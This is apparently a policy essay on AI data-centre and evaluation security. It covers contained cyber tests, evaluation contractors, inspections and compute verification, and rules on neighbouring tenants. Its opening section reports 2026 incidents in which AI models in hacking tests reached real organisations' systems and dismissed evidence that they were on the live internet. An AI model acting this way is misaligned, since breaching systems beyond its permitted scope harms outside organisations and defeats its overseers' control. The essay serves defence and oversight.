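In a cybersecurity test, the danger can come from the model as well as from outsiders or the other party. The testers switch off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping hackers, then tell it to break into a practice target. If the site isn't sealed off from the internet, the model could reach other people's machines too.

A test's packets must be able to reach only machines that belong to the test, as with tenants on a fabric. In 2026, several developers found that their tests had been able to reach other machines.

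Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's July review of 141,006 test runs found six in which models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access that both thought was off. The models were also wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

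Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if Anthropic had read a random 1 percent of the records, it would have had only about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Even the full review missed a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in that set, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

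Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models. It later withdrew part of that judgment because the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. On either account, site operators need security that works even if the model behaves badly.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 gained unauthorised internet access during a test and got into another organisation's systems. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

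Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, the test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, and the invented target had the same name as a real company. Irregular told Google only in late July. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but confirmed the case publicly only when The Wall Street Journal asked in September. It said there was no damage and compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to look for flaws and report them.

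In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI had meant to seal the test site and thought it had. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face's security team noticed the activity and began containing it before OpenAI's disclosure.

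| Case | What failed | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internet access that both companies thought was off | No internet by default, and a check before every run |
| Meta | The same kind of misconfiguration, at the same contractor | The same, with the developer doing its own check |
| Google | The same, plus an invented target with a real company's name | The same, plus a search for real owners of every invented name |
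| Hugging Face | An unknown flaw in a barrier that was in place | A second, independent barrier, and monitoring that can stop a run |

Simply checking before each run whether a test machine could reach the internet would probably have caught the first three failures, but it might well have missed the fourth. The possibility of an unknown flaw is a reason to put one sandbox inside another of a different design, so that a single flaw doesn't open both.

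In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, permit only the connection to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target is more likely to look elsewhere. Instructions should tell the model what it may not do instead of making claims about its surroundings. A monitor should watch each run live and stop it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

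A joint enclave doesn't remove the need for these measures. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its sandbox, the attestation would no longer match and the server would stop at once. That would require continual measurement, not just a report at start-up.

Some evaluators think that sealing the site completely makes the tests worse. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and UK AISI have both argued for testing some models in realistic online environments with controlled internet access. A practice network may indeed be a poor guide to what a model can do in a real one. But in August UK AISI itself reported that a Claude model, to which it had deliberately given internet access, had taken unauthorised actions online. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made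 since and the work that remained. Until someone shows that a monitor can reliably stop a model in time, the case for open access is weak, since the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it.

### One contractor, several rivals

Four rivals, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. OpenAI's incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its clients had made public to the same issue in one test scenario. Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, and said the fix was simple and took less than a day. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

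Sharing a contractor changes the pattern of failures more than their number. Suppose each contractor has a 5 percent chance per year of making a serious error that affects all its clients.

| | Four developers, four contractors | Four developers, one contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are affected | About 1 in 160,000 | 5% |

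A shared contractor therefore makes bad years rarer but much worse. It can also fix an error for everybody at once, and it gains experience that four small firms might not get. On these figures alone, sharing isn't obviously a mistake.

A stronger argument against sharing an evaluation contractor is that its staff could leak secrets. Sequoia, an investor in Irregular, has praised the firm for embedding inside frontier developers, which Sequoia says gives it "unprecedented access". The staff of such a contractor may know what several rivals' unreleased models can do, which safeguards fail, and roughly when each model will come out. One recruited employee could pass all of this to a rival or a state. The 2026 disclosures concern harm to outsiders, and none describes one client's secrets reaching another.

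The contractor also has a conflict when something goes wrong, because warning one client may mean revealing that another has had a problem. Google's experience suggests that a warning can take months, as it heard in late July about events in May. It isn't public when Irregular itself found out.

SC Media's commentary proposes that contracts should cover the evaluator's infrastructure as well as each test, and that every evaluation should leave a record of the configuration it ran on. A client could then find out months later whether a newly discovered fault had affected its tests. Developers should also ask for separate staff and machines for each client, hold the decryption keys themselves, and check the network settings without relying on the contractor's word. Using a second contractor for some of the work would help, though good ones may be scarce.

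Developers can easily overlook risks like these. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in that period from very low to low.

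### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development. As part of that call, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that a series of breaches prompted Amodei's call.

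An embedded evaluator could see things that a visitor with a list of questions would miss, such as how staff respond to warnings and what happens to a model before anyone offers it for testing. How much it sees depends on the terms of its access. The clearest terms so far come from an investigation of past incidents, for which Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The agreement gives METR access to test records from before and after the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. It lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.

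OpenAI has also given METR access. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI has published METR's independent review of its own incident. These steps are useful, but a review after an incident is narrower than a permanent presence. There seems to be no public account yet of an embedded evaluator working under either September promise.

To a security officer, an embedded evaluator is an insider whom the developer can't manage like an employee. An evaluator has reasons to soften its criticism if the developer chooses it, vets it, pays it and can end its access after eight weeks. But without these powers, the developer has to expose its secrets to an outsider it hasn't vetted and can't remove. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer reject a person on stated security grounds, subject to appeal to another body, but not to let it shorten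 the visit because of what the evaluator finds.

Embedded evaluators also learn algorithmic insights, which they will still remember after they leave. METR now has confidential information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it faces the same problem as any contractor that works for rival companies. It could assign different people to each company and keep them from working for the other company for a year or so afterwards. Embedding does not hide test questions from the developer, so a developer that hosts an evaluator still needs a separate way to run secret tests.

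### The evaluator's rack in the leased halls

In the invented example, the developer's staff can reach the evaluator's rack at any time, so confidential computing alone would protect the questions poorly. The two parties could instead put the test server in a cage with two locks and each hold one key, so neither can open it alone. Both would inspect the server before the test and then watch the cage with their own cameras.

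Since the model fits on one server, the test doesn't need an encrypted cluster. The developer loads the weights and the evaluator loads the questions. A capped link lets out only the agreed scores, padded to a fixed length, and both parties erase the disks and memory before either takes anything away.

For a cybersecurity test, the server shouldn't have even that link. The nearest outside machines are the landlord's cooling controls and the computers of the rival's affiliate upstairs, and a model that reached either could do serious harm or start a serious dispute. Before each run, one person from each side should try to reach a harmless machine outside the cage and confirm that the attempt fails. The developer should also ask whether the evaluator works for the affiliate's parent company. If it does, the evaluator should assign different people to the two clients.

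## Admitting a rival on purpose: inspections and jointly used facilities

The developer chooses its evaluator, but two rivals who agree to limit their AI work may have to admit each other's inspectors. Neither is likely to respect a limit if it suspects the other of cheating.

### What managed access is

Managed access is a set of rules that let an inspector check an agreed fact, such as whether a site holds more than 10,000 accelerators, while the host hides everything else. The host's secrets are safe if any two sites with the same answer look identical to the inspector. The inspector needs a guarantee that the host cannot make a non-compliant site look compliant. These aims conflict in practice, because a cover that protects a secret can also hide a violation.

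Managed access is for visitors whom no court can punish for revealing what they see, so the host protects its secrets with covers, escorts and locked doors. Under open access, an inspector can go anywhere and look at anything, so the host can keep nothing secret from him. A commercial auditor may also see a great deal, but the client usually chooses and pays him, and a court can punish him for breaking confidentiality.

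A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal an exact figure. If an inspector can keep asking whether a site has more than a certain number of accelerators, halving the range each time, they can determine any count up to 131,072 with 17 questions. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand on the questions and how often the inspector may ask them.

### Counting warheads under covers

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of this kind in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, counts on-site inspections and continuous monitoring at factory gates among the treaty's most remarkable changes. American inspectors stayed outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out. The plant made a permitted missile that resembled a banned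 one, so the inspectors X-rayed part of it. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the X-ray machine should operate, the Soviets drove missiles out without an X-ray.

START, signed in 1991, also limited warheads, which inspectors had to count without learning how they worked. Under the US Department of State's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, the host could prepare the front of a missile for viewing at a place it chose. A draft of the next treaty, New START, in a leaked State Department cable from 2009, lets the host cover the warheads, known as shrouding, provided that inspectors can still count them. While the host prepares the missile, inspectors can watch or seal the exits so that nobody removes a warhead.

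A rigid cover can also conceal an extra warhead. For the SS-25 missile, a US Government document records that Russia would allow seals on the cover and more measurements of it, to confirm that it was the same arrangement inspectors had seen in a demonstration. For the larger SS-18, another US Government document describes soft covers that inspectors could examine beforehand. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors on objects that Russia said were not warheads, which couldn't reveal a warhead's design if Russia was telling the truth.

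There seems to be no public case of an inspector stealing a warhead design during such a visit, though a host might not announce one. The method also worked with new weapons. The War Zone's *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia’s Imminently Operational Hypersonic Missile* reports that Russia showed its Avangard system to American inspectors despite earlier doubts about whether New START covered it.

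The inspections ended for political reasons. Both countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia resisted resuming them in 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US State Department thought the real reason was Russian anger at measures taken over the invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes how inspections under the treaty worked alongside satellites, notifications and a database of each side's weapons. An inspector who counted warheads at one base could check the count against the number declared. AI companies have no equivalent shared database, and satellite images show a data centre's roof but not its chips.

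### Five days' warning at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the host a right to managed access. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present.

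In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it hides is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspection team cannot include citizens of the accusing or accused country. Inspectors must discard any material that proves irrelevant.

No member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Some officials and analysts have worried that an unused right to inspect will stop deterring anyone. These rules are a detailed model, but nobody has tested them against a host determined to cheat.

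The chemical inspection rules would also need changes for computing. The host can learn which site will be inspected as little as 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them in. A host that uses all this time has at least five days to hide evidence. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people. This works for drums of chemicals, which are hard to carry and leave traces, but a drive holding a terabyte of model weights fits in a pocket, and destroying the key to an encrypted disk takes seconds. Inspectors of a training site therefore need records that begin long before they arrive.

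### Preparing the hosts

Most of the guards and engineers who have to apply these rules have never met a foreign inspector. *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996) describes a programme that the US Defense Department set up in 1990 to prepare defence sites. The department's On-Site Inspection Agency led it, with help from the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Energy and Commerce. Under a Defense Department directive, specially trained people would give advice and security education to sites that might face inspections or overflights.

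Site managers have to know what inspectors may demand, what they can refuse, who will escort the inspectors and what to cover from view. They need to protect secrets without refusing so much that they appear to be cheating. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the programme works, because the sites would keep any failures secret. AI companies could copy it cheaply by holding practice inspections before any treaty exists.

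### Turning a measurement into yes or no

Physical covers work when the agreed fact is visible from outside, such as the number of warheads. Proving that a sealed container holds a warhead requires measuring the container's radiation, and the detailed reading could reveal the warhead's design. A device called an information barrier takes the reading, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a green or red light.

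The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No arms control treaty has yet relied on one to confirm warheads. Both sides must trust the same box, but the host worries that it stores the secret reading, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns the light green. One remedy is to build several boxes and let each side pick some at random to take apart before they use the others.

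### What an inspector of a training site would check

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector has to confirm both that the work a host declares is real and follows the rules, and that there is no large-scale undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The table lists some checks that could help.

| Fact to confirm | Possible check | What it could expose | How to limit the exposure |
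|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | Count servers and open a random sample | Layout, cooling and the scale of training | Covers with openings for serial numbers |
| Total power use | Meter on the supply | When runs start, stop and fail | Report only daily totals |
| Type of workload | Patterns in power or network traffic | Training methods and progress | Sealed device that reports only a category |
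| No hidden work | Records of traffic, and re-running some of the work | Weights, data and code | Encrypted records and a jointly guarded cluster |
| No forbidden research | Review of code | Algorithmic insights | AI reviewer that reports only violations |

Even a count of accelerators could help a rival estimate when the developer's next model will be ready. For example, 10,000 accelerators that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 260 days to train a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

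*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. That is probably true for counting chips, but it is less true for identifying a workload, because a rack looks much the same whatever it is running.

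Patterns in power use may distinguish training from answering users' questions, but Baker and colleagues consider this evidence too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training breaks a rule. Reviewing code is more precise, but it exposes the secrets a rival most wants. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could report violations without showing proprietary details to human inspectors. Both sides would have to confirm that the AI had read all the code and that nothing in the code could manipulate it.

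### How much a power meter can rule out

A power meter seems attractive because the inspector never touches the host's machines. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing a host could hide from such a meter.

The same operation can use very different amounts of energy. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the cost ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. A host could do its declared work more cheaply than the inspector has to allow for, and spend the saved energy on secret work. The most it could hide, as a share of the machine's capacity in the declared format, is

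β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ.

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that work could use per operation, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about idle power, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by the time left on the chip.

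Suppose the host declares 16-bit work that fills 42 percent of the capacity, and secretly runs 8-bit work at twice the speed. The measured values give

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, and (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

The meter therefore can't rule out secret work equal to 116 percent of the declared capacity. A real machine may not reach this upper bound, but the researchers found a way to schedule work that hid at least 41 percent. The bound falls to 5.9 percent in the most restricted case, where the inspector can also re-run the declared work under known conditions.

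These figures come from one model of GPU, and the calculation assumes a perfect meter and a host that did the work it declared. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, 5.9 percent is equivalent to 590 of them. That is a small part of what a frontier training run uses, but plenty for research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 GPUs provide. A power meter could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but not a ban on research.

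### Network taps and a cluster that both sides guard

A tap on the site's outside cables gives a more exact record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of all data entering or leaving the data centre and sends the inspector only those. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of the signal to the inspector, so the host can check that nothing else is being sent.

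The host keeps the original data. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the host must send the matching data to a separate facility. That facility re-runs the declared model to see whether it produces the recorded answers. If the host has misreported 1 record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

The device also evens out the timing of packets and rewrites parts of them that could carry hidden messages. It does so with random numbers that both parties help generate, so neither has to trust the other's processor.

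The taps make it harder to send the results of secret work out of the site, but they don't prevent the work itself. People leaving the site also have to be checked for disks. Users' questions are free-form text, which can hide incoming messages. Re-running a model exactly is difficult because small differences in calculation can change its answers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so somebody could test the idea fairly soon.

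Both sides also have to trust the separate facility. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster in which each party controls the part it worries about most. The inspector supplies and operates the chips, so the host can't falsify the tests. The host controls the room, blocks radio signals, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and limits how much data goes out. The arrangement resembles the outside evaluator's two-lock cage, on a larger scale.

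The cluster can be much smaller than the site it checks. Re-running a random 0.1% of the segments in a training run that used 10,000 accelerators would occupy only 10 accelerators for the length of the original run, though a large model would need more than 10 to fit in memory. A host might still invent a training record that passes this test, so the inspector would need further checks.

Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. They also recommend confidential whistleblowing programmes and interviews, which need no new hardware. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large project may be hard to keep secret. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the research. A rival could also station inspectors at the site full-time, as Scher notes American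 regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors are their own country's officials, and a rival's would have years to learn the host's methods.

### Does visibility calm a rival or arm it?

The argument for letting rivals look has four premises:

1. A rival that can't see the other's progress will assume the worst.
2. Its fear makes it race, neglect safety or plan sabotage.
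3. A limited inspection can replace the fear with a fact.
4. The fact will usually be reassuring.

The "missile gap" is good evidence for this view. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1960 and 1961 helped show that it had only a handful. Similar fears affect AI policy. In an interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether he would support a pause in dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too.

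The fourth premise is the weakest. After Washington revealed that it knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, Moscow felt more exposed, and some historians think this contributed to its decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. An AI developer that discovers it is two years behind may likewise race harder. Showing a developer that its rival is obeying a limit is therefore more likely to calm it than showing it what the rival has achieved.

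Opponents of access argue from these premises:

1. A rival will send people trained to notice and steal more than they came to check.
2. Some of the most valuable secrets are small enough to remember.
3. The host can't cover every clue, because it doesn't know what the rival has already worked out.
4. A stolen secret is gone for good, while an inspection proves a fact only for that day.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and intensify a race. A stolen algorithmic insight might do the same, and a visitor could take one just by remembering it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how a similar fear of losing trade secrets led the American drug industry to lobby in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, which still has no inspection system.

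These premises support keeping a rival's engineers away from researchers, code and screens. They give much less reason to oppose a chip count by neutral inspectors or a cable that carries only hashes, because such checks expose very little that could be stolen. The rival may also already be renting the floor above and reading the building's power use, yet opponents tend to compare an inspection with perfect secrecy. It seems right to start with counts, meters and taps, and to keep inspectors out of research areas until there is better evidence.

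Trials could provide that evidence. A friendly government could send AI specialists to inspect a site where the host has planted a secret and a violation, then question them about what they found. The organisers would record how often the specialists learned the secret and how often they missed the violation. They would need many trials, since a method that leaks the secret in 14 percent of visits would have about a 1 in 20 chance of leaking nothing in 20 visits. It would be much harder to test whether seeing the site calms rivals, because researchers would need to know whether governments changed their estimates and spending after a visit.

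The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, which could be a place to propose joint trials. There is no public sign that they have agreed to inspect each other's sites.

### The rival visits the leased halls

In the invented example, suppose two governments have agreed to limit each company to 10,000 accelerators in the building. The developer must then admit inspectors acting for the rival whose affiliate rents the floor above. Competition law may forbid the two companies from exchanging such information directly, so the governments should run the inspection and report only whether each company is within the limit.

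The inspectors should come from neither country and leave their phones and other devices outside. Before the inspection, the developer's custodians switch off the screens and cover the racks, leaving only the serial numbers visible. There are 313 racks, each holding four servers with eight accelerators apiece. At a minute per rack, the count takes a little over five hours. The custodians then open a few servers that the inspectors pick at random, to confirm that each has eight accelerators.

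The shielded room with the finished weights stays locked, so the developer needs another way to show inspectors that it isn't hiding a large cluster there. It could let them measure the room from outside and read the meter on its power supply. If the room draws 30 kilowatts, it can't be running thousands of accelerators, though it could still contain some that are switched off. To rule that out, the developer could remove the disks and let one inspector look in from the doorway.

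Inspectors would count the accelerators upstairs under the same rules, and the developer could ask them to check the floor above its halls for listening equipment. An ordinary lease wouldn't give the developer that right. Both companies should search their own rooms after each visit. Even an accurate count in this building can't show whether either company has another cluster elsewhere, so the governments would also need to track where accelerators go after they leave the factory.

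## Rules on who may operate near an AI site

Locks, shields and escorts protect a developer from its neighbours, whoever they are. Sometimes the developer can also influence who operates nearby, through its lease or with a government's help.

The simplest way to control who operates near an AI site is through the lease. Shops often get a landlord to promise not to rent the next unit to a competitor, and an AI developer can ask for the same. It can also ask for notice of new tenants, first refusal on adjoining floors, and the right to leave if the landlord's ownership changes. These clauses bind the landlord as soon as both sides sign. But they won't remove a tenant who is already there, and when space is scarce the landlord can easily find a customer who asks for less.

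### The mine beside the missile base

In June 2022, a group of companies called MineOne bought about 12 acres (5 hectares) in a business park in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and equipped the site to mine cryptocurrency. Chinese nationals ultimately owned most of MineOne. The land was within a mile (1.6 kilometres) of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews certain foreign investments and land deals near sensitive sites. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024) explains that MineOne notified the committee only after the committee had begun investigating a tip from a member of the public. The committee objected to the site's closeness to the base and to specialised equipment,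 some of it foreign-made, that could help with spying. It can accept a security agreement only if the agreement would be effective and the committee could verify compliance. It decided that no agreement with MineOne would meet these conditions, and referred the case to President Biden.

Biden prohibited the purchase on 13 May 2024. His order, published as the Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024), immediately barred MineOne from accessing the site, in person or over a network, except to carry out the order. The company had 90 days to remove its equipment and everything it had built, above and below ground, and 120 days to sell, and had to certify its compliance every week. The committee could inspect the site and MineOne's records, and had ten business days to object to any buyer, for instance because of family or business ties to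 MineOne.

Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* reports that this was the first time a president had blocked a real-estate deal. CoStar's *Wyoming data center site up for grabs* reports that the local development organisation then considered reclaiming the land, even though a Las Vegas firm already had an agreement to buy it from MineOne. By November, according to *Following Wyoming Example, Feds Limit Foreign Crypto Mines Near Military Bases* (Jean, 2024), the site was "formerly Chinese-owned" and the Treasury was adding more military installations to the list that the committee protects.

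The government acted on what MineOne could do from its location, and neither the order nor the Treasury's statement accuses the company of spying. But the order came 23 months after the purchase, and an eavesdropper could have collected a great deal in that time.

The review is still in force, but it gives AI developers little direct protection. The committee's power over land deals depends on how close the land is to certain sensitive government sites, and a private AI campus doesn't count as one just because it holds valuable model weights. Microsoft lost the Chinese-owned mine as a neighbour because their shared business park happened to be near a missile base. The committee could be more useful when a foreign company wants to buy an American landlord, since Shah and Feldman say it could block foreign ownership of data centres.

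### Conditions for storing weights abroad

American export rules briefly included security conditions for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export the weights of the most powerful closed models to the third tier, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the first tier could store them, in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and independence of supply. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

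According to Shah and Feldman, the safeguards also included keeping weights on separate servers from those holding other companies' data. That would have prevented many attacks that need a shared machine, but not attacks using an antenna on the floor above.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit agency of Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department didn't formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the specific control on model weights and a scheme for approving data centres in advance are gone. Hogan Lovells' *U.S.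 Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* says that scheme's basic security duties were to begin in January 2026, after the department had stopped enforcing the rule.

### Checking who the customers are

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI models, much as banks verify their customers. Shah and Feldman describe the proposal as effectively dead.

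The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains a narrower version. It took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

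Chip suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

The rule will probably reduce the number of large Chinese customers in buildings full of American chips, but its purpose is to limit Chinese companies' computing power, not to protect their neighbours. At the density of the leased halls, 750 accelerators fill about two dozen racks, while an eavesdropper may need only one rack. The licence requirement also exempts commercial recommendation systems, so a Chinese social-media company could still rent thousands of accelerators for that purpose. The customer records go to the chip supplier, so a tenant has to ask the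 landlord who its neighbours are.

A court may also have to decide whether the department can regulate rented computing at all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it.

### Chinese equipment in American data centres

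The Commerce Department also drafted restrictions on selling Chinese equipment for data centres in the United States. *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says the administration shelved them before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Two of Reuters' sources said that after a trade truce in October 2025, leaders told the office responsible for foreign technology threats to focus on Iran and Russia. The office's head was forced out in January 2026.

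David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, attributed the delay to China's ability to restrict exports of rare-earth minerals, which "ties the president's hands". Both may be right, since the equipment can be a risk even if the government has good reason to fear retaliation.

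A narrower restriction is in force. From 30 June 2026, a law described by DLA Piper (2026) bars the Defense Department from buying from companies on its list of Chinese military companies, with some exceptions. A year later, the ban extends to products that contain those companies' goods. Developers that sell to the department may therefore have to check their equipment, but the law doesn't require this of other developers.

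### Standards that nobody has to follow

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, NIST SP 800-239, is the closest thing to an official American security standard for AI data centres. Its comment period closed on 25 September 2026. The draft leaves areas such as the building, staff and supply chain to separate work, though these are some of the most important for a developer worried about its neighbours.

The NIST draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, intended to lead to guidelines. It is voluntary for organisations outside government, and would remain so if NIST finalised it in its present form. The SL5 draft is also voluntary. A customer or insurer could make either one binding by contract, which may happen sooner than legislation.

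Some binding laws do require data centres to isolate information. Guo and Tomlinson mention European privacy law, American rules on patient records and government requirements for sensitive unclassified data. A hospital's records in a shared building may therefore have more legal protection than a frontier model in the next rack.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
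| Foreign-investment review | In force | Foreign buyers of certain US businesses, and of land near sensitive sites |
| Conditions for storing weights abroad | Rescinded, never enforced | Nobody |
| Customer checks by US cloud companies | Proposed in 2024, effectively dead | Nobody |
| Rule on remote access to chips | In force, open for comment | Companies that supply or hold advanced US chips |
| Limits on Chinese data-centre equipment | Shelved | Nobody |
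| Defense Department purchasing ban | First stage in force | The department and, indirectly, its suppliers |
| NIST and SL5 drafts | Voluntary drafts | Nobody, unless a contract requires them |

### Sites in South-East Asia and the Gulf

American regulators can't inspect a landlord in Kuala Lumpur as they could one in the United States, so they attach conditions to chip exports. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because somebody might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. An American developer can therefore equip a data hall in Malaysia without a licence, and the export rules no longer set specific security conditions for the model weights it keeps there.

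Host governments are adding rules of their own. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Disclosure may help catch smugglers, but it also gives the government, and anyone who can get at its files, a good idea of each cluster's size.

The United States has gone furthest in negotiating terms with the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a more favourable export group. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that the bureau cited the country's commitments to protect sensitive American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) reports that named companies there can receive certain advanced chips without a licence. Under the November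 rule, deals involving anyone else need a licence.

Under an earlier arrangement, the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to remove Chinese hardware from its operations when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Public accounts of these arrangements are much clearer about chips and equipment than about who may work in the halls. A list of approved chip buyers also doesn't control who may rent the hall next door, so a developer should get the landlord's written promise about who the neighbouring tenants may be.

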